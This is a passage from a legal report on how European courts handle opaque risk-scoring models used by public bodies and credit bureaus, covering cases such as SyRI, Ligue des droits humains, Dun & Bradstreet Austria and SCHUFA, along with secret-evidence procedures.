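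The policy must also specify whom investigators may investigate, but the agency can only write something like "claimants with scores in the top tenth". The London police can explain a person's place on the watchlist by pointing to a warrant or evidence of an offence, whereas the agency can point only to the claimant's score of 0.83. The fourth step of the argument fails because the model has chosen whom to single out, which the London police do themselves when they compile a watchlist. The second step also fails, because no person chose this claimant.

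The agency has a good answer, which is that no official acted on a whim, since the model scored every claimant in the same way and staff had no say in who ranked highest. Holgate and Farbey quote Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge, who said in a 2019 case that a rule requiring officials to act in every case it covers does not necessarily raise the legality problem that a discretion does. Such a rule may be too harsh, but that is a question of proportionality. If "arbitrary" means only that an official could do as he pleased, a model that nobody understands might pass the test more easily than an experienced investigator would.

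However, Lord Sumption was discussing rules on the disclosure of criminal records, which a person can read and apply to herself. A claimant who reads "scores in the top tenth" can't tell whether she is likely to be in it. Like the category that failed in South Wales, the phrase could cover anyone. The agency's staff could not add a person they disliked, as a South Wales officer could, but the claimant still doesn't know what would expose her to an investigation.

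Officials' preferences can also get into a model through its data. Rotterdam's model used caseworkers' remarks on people's appearance. If a caseworker picked out a claimant for investigation because he disliked how she dressed, that would be predilection in Lord Bingham's sense. It would be strange if acting on the same dislike became lawful because it influenced the decision through a model with 500 decision trees. Rules on who may run the model would not keep such preferences out, though a rule on which data it may use could help.

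The human check is weaker as well. A London officer who compares two pictures is answering the same question as the software. The agency's investigator answers a different one. By reading the claimant's bank statements and visiting her home, he may find out whether she broke a rule, but not whether there was a good reason to suspect her in the first place. He also has to intrude on her privacy to get his answer. On the earlier reading of Rotterdam's figures, about 68 of every 100 people the model flagged had done nothing wrong. (This isn't directly comparable with London's 2.1 percent, which counts mistaken identities and not mistaken suspicions.)

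The London policy does use one score as a reason for action. To find crime hotspots, the police divide the map into hexagons with sides of 200 metres. They score each hexagon on the number of crimes over three years, the harm those crimes caused and the number of days on which crimes occurred, then adjust the score for the neighbouring hexagons. A police witness explained this to the court in a paragraph, and the claimants could have disputed any part of it, such as whether harm should count. The judges did not object to the method, but its three inputs are easy to understand, and it selects places for cameras rather than people to investigate.

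### Human hunches are opaque too

The agency could object that this demands more of a model than of the people it replaced. An investigator who says a claim "felt wrong" has not stated a rule either, and she may judge an identical claim differently next week. The agency can also test its model on 10,000 past cases, which nobody can do with an investigator's instincts.

Courts have not always accepted hunches, though. *Gillan and Quinton v. the United Kingdom* (2010) concerned a power to stop and search people under terrorism law. The House of Lords had found the power lawful, but the European Court of Human Rights disagreed, noting that officers could search someone on a "hunch" or "professional intuition" without suspecting the person of anything. By contrast, Britain's Supreme Court upheld a different search power in 2015. Officers could use that power in an area only if there was a reasonable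 belief supported by evidence, and they had to tell each person why they were searching them.

*Thompson and Carlo* helps the agency more. The London police may use "operational experience" as well as crime data to identify hotspots, and the claimants called this term too opaque and subjective. Holgate and Farbey disagreed. They took the term to mean the force's collective, evidence-based knowledge of London, and held that the public was not entitled to a breakdown of the judgments behind it. The agency could describe its model in almost the same words, as its collective experience of past investigations in numerical form.

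But the police must use their experience to reach a specific conclusion, namely that crime in an area is among the highest or fastest-rising in that part of London, and others can check that conclusion against the crime figures. The only comparable way to check a claimant's score is to carry out the investigation that the score is supposed to justify. A court can also ask a police officer to explain her judgment. People sometimes invent their reasons afterwards, but a judge can still hold the officer to the reason she gives and reject it if it is bad. No witness from the agency could explain why the model gave a claimant a particular score.

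Some official choices need no individual reason. The agency could probably select claimants at random for a light check, and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions already includes control cases in its reviews. If a high score leads only to a day's delay, clear rules and decent error rates may well be enough, since the Court of Appeal requires less precise law when the intrusion is small. But random selection spreads the burden evenly, whereas a model may repeatedly send investigators to the same kinds of people. And few people would accept a home visit based on an investigator's unexplained hunch, so comparing a score to a hunch is a poor argument for allowing visits based on unexplained scores.

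## Must the system's own criteria be stated?

If a model chooses whom a benefits agency's investigators visit, its criteria are arguably part of the rule, so a court that reads only the agency's policy misses part of that rule. Between 2018 and 2023, four European courts ruled on systems that select or assess people automatically. All four wanted more than clear rules about use, but they differed on how much more. None of them had to rule on a model that its own operator could not explain.

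### Air passengers and "pre-determined" criteria

An EU directive of 2016 requires airlines to send booking data (passenger name records, or PNR) to a special unit in each member state. The unit checks the data by computer before passengers arrive or leave. It compares the data with databases of wanted people and may also apply "pre-determined criteria" to find passengers whom nobody yet suspects of terrorism or serious crime. Janneke Gerards, in Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), quotes the European Commission's example of a passenger who takes a route popular with drug traffickers, buys the ticket at the last moment and pays in cash. An officer has to review every match. In 2018 and 2019, these reviews showed that the computer had been wrong about at least five out of six people it identified.

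In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It held in paragraph 194 that the word "pre-determined" rules out artificial intelligence in self-learning systems that are "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", in particular the criteria and the weight each one carries.

In paragraph 195 the court said that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged a particular passenger. The officer's review of each match, and the checks by supervisory authorities, could then become pointless. The passenger might also lose the effective remedy guaranteed by Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, because she could not properly argue that the result was discriminatory.

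The court also set out requirements for the criteria. They must target people who might reasonably be suspected of the relevant crimes. They may refer to how passengers behave when they prepare for a flight and travel, but they must not put people of a particular ethnic origin or religion at a disadvantage, even indirectly. They must take account of circumstances that count in a passenger's favour as well as those that count against her. The unit must also update them regularly, partly to reduce false matches. Checking whether criteria meet these requirements seems impossible without being able to say what the criteria are.

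The authorities need not tell the passenger the criteria while they are still dealing with her case, but she must be able to understand how the criteria and the programs work, so that she can decide whether to sue. If she sues, the court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs work. The passenger must be able to examine all of this too, unless state security is at stake. The unit's data protection officer must also have access to the criteria, and the national supervisory authority may inspect them.

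Evelien Brouwer, in Verfassungsblog's *Challenging Bias and Discrimination in Automated Border Decisions* (2023), asks how someone barred from a flight could estimate her chances in court without knowing the criteria. This is a fair objection to what the passenger is told at the start, but it matters less for the judge, who will see the criteria if the case goes ahead. In that respect the ruling resembles the *Big Brother Watch* judgment, under which a supervisor could examine search selectors that the public never saw.

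### Decisions by algorithm alone

France's Conseil constitutionnel dealt with self-learning systems in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), four years before the EU court did. A new law allowed public bodies to make decisions about individuals based solely on an algorithm. The senators who challenged it pointed out that some algorithms can revise their own rules, in which case the authority would not know which rules it had applied.

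The judges upheld the law, on the understanding that the operator defines the rules and criteria in advance. They added that the operator must keep control of the algorithm and any changes to it, so that the operator can explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled her case. They concluded that an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the operator's control and validation cannot be the sole basis for a decision.

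French law treats secrecy similarly. A person can ask for the algorithm's main characteristics, and a judge can demand them. An operator that cannot communicate the algorithm's working principles without revealing a protected secret may not leave the decision to the algorithm alone. The person can also appeal within the administration, and the officials who hear the appeal may not rely exclusively on the algorithm. The appeal gives her a new decision with human reasons, even if the first decision gave no reasons she could follow.

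However, the imagined benefits agency would escape most of these conditions. It uses its model only to choose whom to investigate, and an investigator then decides whether to cut the payments. The French ruling covers decisions that an algorithm makes by itself, so the agency could argue in a French court that the ruling did not apply.

### SyRI and the garages

The District Court of The Hague (2020) took a stricter view of selection in a case about SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), which the Dutch government used to find people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour law fraud. SyRI linked files from several public bodies and could draw on 17 categories of data. Its risk model awarded points for each indicator that applied to a person. If the total passed a cut-off, the case became a potential hit, and the labour inspectorate could submit a risk report that other authorities could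 use for up to 20 months. The court held that such a report significantly affected a person's private life, whether or not an investigation or penalty followed.

The claimants in the SyRI case, a group of civil society organisations, said that the system used deep learning and searched for unknown patterns. The State said that it compared existing records using a simple decision tree. But the State refused to show anyone, including the judges, the risk model or the indicators, on the grounds that citizens might adjust their behaviour. The court therefore could not check the State's description. It accepted as a working assumption that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but noted that the law allowed it.

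The State's worry about evasion is reasonable for some indicators. One of the few examples in the legislative history is the combination of several lock-up garages and a run of newly registered vehicles. A person who knows that the authorities look for this might register the next car in a cousin's name. That risk is a reason to keep the indicators from the public, but it does not explain why a judge should not see them.

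The SyRI law listed the 17 categories of data exhaustively, and the government announced each project in its official gazette. The court found this insufficient because the law contained nothing about which facts could justify the conclusion that a person posed an increased risk, how the risk model worked, or how the inspectorate had validated it. A person could therefore hardly defend herself against a risk report. The court also saw a danger that SyRI would make connections based on bias, for example against people with an immigration background. The government had so far used SyRI only in what it called problem districts.

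The judgment is the closest of the four to the benefits agency's case, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the judges annulled the scheme's legal effect because its lack of transparency and verifiability meant that the interference was not "necessary in a democratic society". They expressly left open whether the law was accessible and foreseeable. Second, SyRI's criteria were secret. As far as outsiders could tell, officials had a list of indicators and would not disclose it, so a private hearing might have solved much of the problem. The benefits agency has no such list to disclose, because its model is opaque. It would be odd for the Dutch judges to reject criteria that they could not verify but accept criteria that nobody can verify, though they did not have to decide that question.

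According to Privacy First, one of the organisations behind the case, the government did not appeal. No higher court has therefore reviewed this reasoning.

### Police databases in Hesse and Hamburg

In *Automated data analysis* (2023), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court examined laws that let the police in Hesse and Hamburg link their databases and search them for connections. The Hesse police did this with Palantir software in about 14,000 cases a year. Around 12,000 of these were precautions to prevent serious crimes rather than responses to a danger. Hamburg had never used its law. The court found the precautionary powers unconstitutional in both states.

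The court did not demand the same precision from every law. The police may use intrusive methods of analysis if facts point to an identifiable danger to something very important, such as a person's life. If the legislature wants to let them search before such facts exist, the statute must limit the data and methods so that the search intrudes less. Among other limits, it must explicitly rule out self-learning systems.

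bidt's *Artificial intelligence in court* explains that Hesse used an ordinary algorithm, but its law was broad enough to permit artificial intelligence, and the court set its standards accordingly. Nobody needed to prove that Hesse was actually using artificial intelligence. Hamburg's legislators had seen this difficulty and replaced the word "analysis" with "interpretation" in their bill, mainly to signal that the police would not be using self-learning algorithms, though a claimant could understandably miss that signal.

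The court's reasons were similar to those of the CJEU, whose judgment it cited. A self-learning system can refine the profiles that officers use or create new ones. As it moves away from what people programmed, its results become harder to check, and state oversight could become impossible. The court did not ban such systems from police work altogether, but it said they need special procedural safeguards. It did not specify those safeguards because the complainants had not argued that point well enough for it to be admissible.

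The German judges also relied on publication more than the others did. People rarely find out that the police have analysed their data, so they rarely sue, and the courts get few chances to clarify a vague power. To make up for this, where the legislature allows early searches and leaves the details to the authorities, the authorities must set out in general terms the criteria that apply in individual cases, document them and publish them. Data protection officers can then compare what the police did with those criteria.

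The German civil rights organisation GFF, which brought the case, had two more complaints pending in 2026, one against the rules in Bavaria and one against the current rules in Hesse.

### Would it help to freeze the model?

"Self-learning" could describe any learned system, or only one that continues to learn while in use. In a system that continues to learn, the program adjusts the weights whenever an investigator closes a case, so the model that scores claimants in June differs from the one that scored them in May. The benefits agency's model is frozen, meaning that its weights stay the same until somebody trains a new version. If paragraph 194 of the CJEU judgment concerns only systems that change in use, it poses little legal risk to the agency.

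Commentators have not settled the point. Gerards calls the paragraph ambiguous and thinks it may allow machine learning under very strict conditions. Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula, in *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), call the exact scope of the ban debatable. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, another commentary, reads the passage as a limit on using self-learning algorithms to develop the criteria. That limit could also apply to a frozen model, because its criteria developed during training.

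The wording of the paragraph favours the agency. A frozen model can't modify anything, with or without human review. Its weights are fixed before it processes the first claimant's details, so they are pre-determined in the ordinary sense of the word. The court also told the passenger units to update their criteria regularly, so it must have objected only to changes that no human had made or checked. The Conseil constitutionnel likewise excluded only algorithms that revise their rules without the operator's control and validation.

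Freezing has practical advantages too. A frozen model of the agency's type always gives the same score to claimants with the same details, and an expert can repeat the calculation a year later. Gerards compares training to taking a snapshot. The data change after the developers have approved the model, so many systems keep updating themselves to stay relevant, and their operators can easily stop understanding how they work. An operator that freezes its model avoids this problem, but the model slowly goes out of date.

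But a neural network is just as hard to explain when its weights are fixed. The agency could reply that "such technology" in paragraph 195, on opacity, means systems that modify themselves. That reading is grammatically correct, but the court attributed the opacity to the way artificial intelligence works and did not mention updating as its cause. If the concern is that nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, it applies to both fixed and self-modifying models.

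It is also unclear what would count as "human intervention or review". Suppose the agency retrains its model every month, and a manager approves each new version after looking at its accuracy. With the small regression from the start of this report, the manager could see that the coefficient for moving house had risen from 0.8 to 1.1 and ask why. With the neural network, she would see that a million weights had shifted slightly and that the model now finds a few more incorrect claims. She would have reviewed the model's performance without learning how the criteria and their weighting had changed, and those changes were the court's concern.

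The Federal Constitutional Court observed that even a rigidly programmed system can be complex and largely impossible for its users and the people it affects to scrutinize. It required a protective legal framework for such systems rather than a ban.

The narrow reading of paragraph 194 seems the better one, but it does not help the agency much. The later paragraphs of the judgment require criteria that target people for good reasons, that count exonerating facts and that a court can examine. An opaque frozen model could satisfy paragraph 194 and still fail all three requirements. The agency might give the judge the file of weights and say that these are the criteria. That would be true in a sense, and it would meet a duty to hand over the criteria, but not the duty to ensure that the person can understand how they work.

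An operator can avoid most of the dispute by training a model, studying the patterns it finds and letting officials write the useful ones down as rules. Gerards imagines an algorithm that links terrorism to late booking, online searches about planes, frequent visits to the airport toilets and messages in a certain language. An official could strike out the language, which may stand in for ethnic origin, and question whether the toilet visits are relevant. Only the written rules would then select passengers. If *A Directive altered beyond recognition* is right, the court meant to restrict even this use, although a criterion that an official has read, judged and adopted has had about as much human review as one could ask for. The operator would probably lose some accuracy, because a short list of rules can't capture everything in a large model.

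### When, which data and what result

The courts' demands for foreseeability are easier to compare if we separate three things a law can let people foresee: when an agency will use a system, which data it will consider, and what result will follow from those data. The agency can disclose the first two for any model, however opaque. For example, it can announce that it scores all current claimants once a year and publish the list of inputs, but a claimant still could not tell from this whether missed appointments count against her.

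| Court | When the system is used | Which data count | What result follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJEU | Only against terrorism and serious crime linked to air travel | Only clearly defined booking data and databases | Criteria fixed in advance, open to the reviewing court and in most cases to the passenger |
| Conseil constitutionnel | The decision must mention that an algorithm made it | No sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin | Criteria defined in advance, and an intelligible explanation afterwards |
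| Federal Constitutional Court | For intrusive methods, only if there is an identifiable danger | For earlier searches, only data within limits set by law | For earlier searches, published general criteria and no self-learning systems |
| District Court of The Hague | Foreseeability left open | Foreseeability left open, though a list of 17 categories did not save the law | Foreseeability left open, but the law had to show which facts could indicate a risk |

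The CJEU set strict limits on data. The airlines' records had a field called "general remarks", which could contain anything, so the court confined it to the details about unaccompanied children that the directive lists beside it. The directive also allowed comparisons with "relevant databases", which the court considered too vague and limited to databases of people and objects that the authorities are looking for. The court could make these corrections because data fields and databases have names, so a judge can specify which ones to exclude. A judge cannot do the same with the part of a neural network that has learned to treat frequent house moves as suspicious.

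The French and EU judges wanted the criteria to exist in a usable form before the system applies them, and somebody independent to be able to check them afterwards. None of the four courts required that a person be able to predict her own result. An air passenger, for example, does not have to know in advance which travel habits will get her flagged. People may also be able to predict results that a court cannot check. If the agency put a calculator on its website, claimants could enter their details and foresee every score, but a court would still not know whether there was a lawful reason for it.

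The calculator would also invite the evasion that the Dutch government feared. But it shows that stating the criteria matters less for warning people than for controlling the authority. A person needs to see the agency's rule, not just a number, to object that the rule is irrational or that it punishes people for being poor.

How far these rulings bind a benefits agency is less clear. The CJEU was interpreting a word in an air travel directive, and a welfare statute might not contain that word. The German court's ban applies to police searches without an identifiable danger. Thönnes and Vavoula accept that some of the EU court's standards may be specific to passenger data, but argue that those standards address risks that other systems for predicting threats also pose. The point about effective remedies is the easiest to extend to other settings, because Article 47 applies wherever a public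 body implements EU law. An agency that sends investigators into people's homes may face less demanding rules than a unit that looks for terrorists, but it would struggle to justify giving its claimants less chance to contest a mistake.

Gerards questions the whole approach, because officials who write criteria from their own experience are prone to stereotypes, and it is far from obvious that their profiles produce fewer errors than a model's or are more transparent. She is right that criteria written by people aren't necessarily fair. The passenger units had "pre-determined" criteria and databases in 2018 and 2019, and most of their matches were still wrong. A court that insists on stated criteria may therefore end up with a worse system than the one it rejected, but it could at least find that out. For example, it could read that a rule targets cash payments and ask the unit how many of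 the people who paid cash turned out to be traffickers.

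## What must the affected person see, and what can only the judge see?

In the air passenger ruling, the EU's judges required that a court be able to examine every criterion, even where the passenger could not see them for reasons of state security. Many legal systems divide disclosure this way. The affected person needs to understand a decision well enough to object to it. The judge must also check whether the operator's explanation is true, which usually takes more material than the person could use.

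### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns a woman, known as CK, whom a mobile phone company refused a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rates people's creditworthiness, had assessed her automatically and concluded that she could not afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to explain the logic of its assessment. The firm went to court, arguing that a trade secret entitled it to add nothing to what it had already told her. It had given her only a score and a statement that it had applied "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data.

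The firm lost in 2019 and the ruling became final, but the firm still disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had already done enough. CK sued again, and an administrative court in Vienna had to work out what the firm had to disclose to her.

The Vienna court also noticed that the firm's information seemed to be false. It rated CK's credit standing as very good, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. She could spot this only because the favourable score contradicted the refusal. If the firm had sent her a false explanation that fitted the refusal, she would probably have believed it.

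The court appointed an expert, who said that the firm had to disclose at least:

1. the personal data it had used for each factor, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
2. the mathematical formula behind the score
3. the value it had assigned to CK for each factor
4. the intervals within which different data received the same value

With this information CK could recalculate her score. If everyone aged 25 to 34 received the same value for age, for example, she could look up that value, do the same for her address and sex, and put the results into the formula. If her result differed from the score the phone company received, she would know the explanation was wrong. But a firm could invent a formula that fit one customer. The expert therefore wanted a list of the scores that the same calculation rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, because an invented formula would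 be unlikely to match them.

The expert's list suits a scorecard that adds up a separate value for each fact. The imagined benefits agency could supply the first two items for its neural network, though the formula would contain over a million weights. It could not supply the other two, because the network assigns no separate value to a fact such as the claimant's age. By recalculating the score of 0.83, the claimant could confirm only that the agency had reported its model's output accurately.

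### The explanation CK could demand

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that this is a right to an explanation, because people cannot contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The operator must explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to explain how it had reached the unfavourable result, including why this differed from the favourable one it had sent to CK.

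Under paragraph 59 of the judgment, an operator can't meet this duty merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, since neither is concise or intelligible. Much of the expert's list, sent to CK on its own, would therefore not have met the duty. The court added that complexity does not excuse an operator from explaining.

Under the simpler method suggested in paragraph 62, the Vienna court could accept a statement of the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. With the small regression described earlier, the benefits agency could tell a claimant that her score was 0.45 and would have been 0.27 if she had not moved house that year. She could then reply that she had not moved, or that moving is not a sign of fraud.

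The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to check that the explanation itself was accurate. The EU court answered that CK can see the personal data the firm used and check that they are correct. It did not give her a right to everything she would need to test the firm's explanation, so somebody else may have to test it.

Under the EU court's judgment, an operator that believes the information requested by the affected person contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see (paragraphs 74 to 76). Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would compromise a business secret, but the EU court ruled that a member state may not settle the outcome in advance. The Vienna court had suggested also using the protected material to verify the firm's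 explanation. The EU court's answer mentions only the balancing of interests, but a judge who has both the explanation and the protected material can compare them.

A judge who accepts that something is a trade secret can still let some people on the claimant's side see it. In litigation over stolen trade secrets, EU law lets courts restrict documents to a small group of people who must keep them confidential. The group must include at least one person from each party and the parties' lawyers. A court could use the same arrangement in a dispute about a credit score, so that the claimant's lawyer could challenge the formula without making it public.

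### SCHUFA's table of percentages

According to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the German consumer federation vzbv, Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the EU ruling in October 2026 to SCHUFA, a credit bureau with data on about 68 million people. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of the four cases. In 2023 SCHUFA sent a man a letter with a table of every score it had given businesses about him in the previous year. SCHUFA rated each type of data, such as past payment problems or the length of his credit history, with plus and minus signs. The probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 percent in replies to the same bank, and the letter did not explain why.

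The Higher Regional Court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose how it weighted the criteria that most influenced the score, and to explain how meaningful the score was. It did not require SCHUFA to reveal the algorithm. The Federal Court of Justice set aside the orders against SCHUFA in all four cases and sent the cases back to Dresden. But *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the written reasons were much less favourable to SCHUFA than the result.

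The federal judges agreed that the letter would not be good enough if the right to an explanation applied. SCHUFA would have to explain the criteria behind each rating and how it weighed the types of data against each other. It would also have to explain obvious puzzles, such as the widely differing scores, and could not refuse by making a blanket claim of trade secrecy.

The right applies only if a business relied decisively on the score in deciding whether to make, perform or end a contract. Customers can rarely prove this, because they don't know how the business reached its decision. The court therefore presumes that the score was decisive if SCHUFA sent it to a bank and the bank turned the customer down at around the same time. SCHUFA must then cast doubt on this. Six higher regional courts had asked customers for more evidence.

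Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption but objects that people get a proper explanation only after they have lost a loan or a flat. This delay is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to correct a score before it does damage, but it matters less in a lawsuit about a particular decision, because the damage has usually already happened.

The court also held, in a part of the ruling that could hurt claimants more, that the GDPR gives no right to an explanation of a score's *Aussagekraft* (how informative it is), because information about a model's scientific soundness goes beyond the right of access. By the same reasoning, a Rotterdam welfare recipient could not have used this right to learn how many of the people flagged had done nothing wrong, though that figure would arguably help her more than any list of criteria. Other laws may entitle her to it,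 but if they don't, the judge will have to ask for it.

The duty to explain weightings also assumes that each factor has a fixed weighting. In a neural network, the effect of a factor such as moving house varies from one claimant to the next. The agency could report an average over all claimants, but that average might be wrong for the one who is suing.

Operators can avoid this difficulty by simplifying their models. According to conference slides by Blasek (2025), SCHUFA's old system used more than 250 criteria for its scores in six sectors, and more than 100 of them were partly hard to explain. SCHUFA has been replacing it with a score built on twelve criteria. Hubrig doubts that the new score is as transparent as the company advertises, and vzbv has received complaints about it. Still, a court can check twelve named criteria against the facts much more easily than 250.

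A right to an explanation also needs someone to enforce it. Vienna's city council did nothing to enforce CK's right, and IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Hesse's data protection commissioner has to take action against SCHUFA to make it provide the required information.

### Article 86 and the human investigator

The GDPR right that CK used covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The benefits agency could therefore argue, as it could under the French ruling, that its investigator decided to cut the claimant's payments. She could reply that the model alone chose whose home he would visit, and that this choice was already a decision that significantly affected her. She could cite the EU court's 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, which treated calculating a score as a decision in itself where another organisation relies heavily on it. A court might not extend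 this ruling to the choice of whom to investigate, because an investigation may find nothing.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act largely avoids the problem. It gives a person a right to an explanation when an operator makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a human was involved. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. A model that selects claims for investigation is close to this description, but the agency could argue that it falls just outside.

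Article 86 requires the operator to explain the role that the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. The agency might write that its model selected the claim for review, and that an investigator then found an undeclared partner. Both statements could be true and clear, and the claimant still wouldn't know why the model selected her claim. Article 86 therefore helps claimants learn that a model was involved, but they would learn the model's criteria only if courts read the article generously.

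The AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. The EU's legislators have since agreed to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems of this type until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its date appears unchanged. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so an operator could argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 until those rules apply.

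### Evidence that the claimant may not read

Sometimes a state persuades a court that the affected person must not see the evidence. The judge may then examine it in private, without her, which lawyers call in camera review. The danger is that the judge hears only one side. Courts have developed two partial remedies. A special advocate is a security-cleared lawyer who sees the secret material and argues for her interests, but normally may not discuss the case with her after seeing that material. A gist is a summary that leaves out sensitive details but still lets her answer the accusation.

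The European Court of Human Rights considered both questions in *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009). After the attacks of September 2001, Britain detained foreign nationals without charge because it suspected them of terrorism and could not deport them. A special tribunal reviewed their detention using open and secret evidence, and special advocates could challenge the secret evidence. The European court accepted this arrangement in principle, but held that a detainee must know enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions.

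The court gave the example of an allegation that a detainee had attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates. He could answer it with an alibi, or an innocent explanation for being there, without knowing who had informed on him. But the government had told some of the actual detainees little beyond the accusation that they belonged to named extremist groups. It had accused others of raising money for terrorism without telling them what linked the money to terrorism. The court found a violation in four cases.

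*Regner v. the Czech Republic* (2017) shows that the protection can be much weaker when a person's liberty is not at stake. Václav Regner lost his security clearance, and with it a senior post at the defence ministry, because of an intelligence report that neither he nor his lawyer could read. He also had no special advocate. The European Court of Human Rights still found the proceedings fair, by ten votes to seven, because the Czech judges had seen all the secret documents, could check whether the secrecy was justified, and could overturn the decision. It added that it would have been desirable to give Regner at least a summary of the accusations.

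*Kadi II* (2013) concerned Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen after a United Nations committee linked him to al-Qaeda. In its judgment, the EU's Court of Justice set out what a judge should do when an authority withholds evidence from the affected person. The judge must first decide whether there are good grounds for secrecy. If there are none and the authority still refuses to disclose the evidence, the judge must ignore it and decide the case on the remaining evidence. If the secrecy is justified, the judge looks for a compromise, such as giving the person a summary, and considers whether the evidence deserves less weight because the person could not answer it.

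A gist of the reasons lets the person answer them, but the authority must still prove at least one reason that is sufficient to support the measure. Kadi had received a summary of the reasons against him, most of them specific enough for him to answer in detail. But the EU institutions produced no evidence to support them, and Kadi won.

### ByLock and the raw data

Secret documents in these cases were mostly about what people had done, which a judge can understand without help. Electronic evidence is harder to assess in private. In *Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), a Turkish court had convicted a teacher of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation, mainly because he had allegedly used an encrypted messaging app called ByLock. Turkey's intelligence agency had identified users from data it obtained from the app's server. The teacher denied using the app and asked for the raw data and an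 independent examination.

The prosecution had the raw data, but the defence never received them. The Turkish courts did not explain why, or answer the defendant's request for an examination. There was good reason to worry about mistakes, because Turkish prosecutors had announced in 2017 that other software had redirected more than 11,000 phone numbers to ByLock's servers without their owners' knowledge.

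The European Court of Human Rights found the trial unfair. It accepted that the right to see evidence is not absolute, but held that the Turkish courts had done too little to make up for the disadvantage to the defence. It also observed that the complexity of electronic evidence can make it harder for judges to establish whether it is authentic and accurate.

This observation weakens the case for in camera review of a learned system. In a case like Regner's, a judge can read that an official met certain people and ask whether this makes him a security risk. But a judge who receives ByLock's server records or the benefits agency's model needs help from someone with the skill and motive to look for errors, such as the affected person's own expert. If secrecy rules out an expert chosen by the claimant, a special advocate with a statistician would be much better than a judge reading alone. A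 standing technical overseer might do the same work more cheaply.

*Yalçınkaya* was a criminal case, so a benefits claimant could not demand exactly the same protection. The prosecution's evidence was also different, because the raw data could help settle whether the teacher had used the app. The benefits agency's score may be calculated from correct data and reported accurately, yet still come without a reason.

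### When the file contains no reasons

In camera review gives a judge reasons that someone else already has. According to the Czech courts, the intelligence report on Regner contained specific and detailed information about his conduct and way of life. A British official knew, or could find out, which training camp a suspect had allegedly visited. The legal question was who else could know, and a judge with the file could assess whether the reasons were good.

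Suppose the benefits agency gives a judge everything it has on its neural network. She receives the code, the weights, the list of inputs, the training data and a record that the claimant scored 0.83. No page states why the claimant scored higher than her neighbour. The agency has not removed that page, and a promise of confidentiality won't produce it, because nobody wrote it. **In camera review can overcome secrecy, but it cannot overcome opacity.**

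A special advocate would have the same problem, because she could read the weights but would have no accusation to rebut. Officials could not provide a gist either, because they can only summarise reasons that exist. They could tell the claimant that "the model identified a pattern associated with incorrect claims", but this is less informative than the vague allegations that failed in *A. and Others*. It would be worse if an official, under pressure to provide a gist, guessed at a plausible reason and presented it as the model's.

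A list of the inputs that contributed most to a claimant's score is expert evidence about the model, and the claimant's side should be able to challenge it. Software can now produce such a list, but it does so by estimating from an analysis of the model, and another method may produce a different one. The agency could propose putting the list in each claimant's file and letting the judge summarise it. The list may well be useful, but treating it as a record of reasons would give it too much weight, particularly if only the judge saw it.

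The limit also doesn't apply to every learned system. An agency that uses a regression with a dozen coefficients can show it to the judge on one readable page, and a gist could give the affected person the main factors without their exact weights. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has not disclosed whether its model is this simple. A judge who examined the file in private could find out in an afternoon, perhaps with an expert's help. If the model is this simple, ordinary methods for handling secret evidence might be enough.

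### What a judge can do with the file

Even when the model is opaque, the judge can test an agency's claim to secrecy item by item. Agencies often say that disclosure would help people cheat. That may be true of an input such as owning several garages, which a fraudster could disguise, but it is hardly true of age, because a claimant cannot become older to avoid an investigation. Following *Kadi II*, the judge could ask the agency to justify withholding each item and order it to disclose those it cannot justify. She can see that the use of age need not be secret without understanding how the network combines age with other facts.

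The documents about the model are usually in ordinary language or simple tables. They can show what the agency wanted the model to predict, which data it chose, who approved it and what problems staff reported. In Rotterdam, a judge with the training data could have discovered the shortage of young people in it and asked about the unexplained language code. A statistician would help the judge interpret the error records, but she could see without one whether the agency had ever compared error rates between groups and how it responded to any difference it found. An agency that ignored internal warnings may have acted unlawfully, regardless of how its model works.

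The judge can also compare what the agency told the claimant with what is in the file. In CK's case, this meant comparing the favourable score with the unfavourable assessment, which required no mathematics. The judge could check whether the claimant's data were correct, whether the score in the letter was the one that triggered the investigation, and whether the model used an input that the agency had denied using. The British tribunal in *Liberty v GCHQ* similarly compared secret rules with their public description. Such checks can catch a false statement about a model, including one made in good faith.

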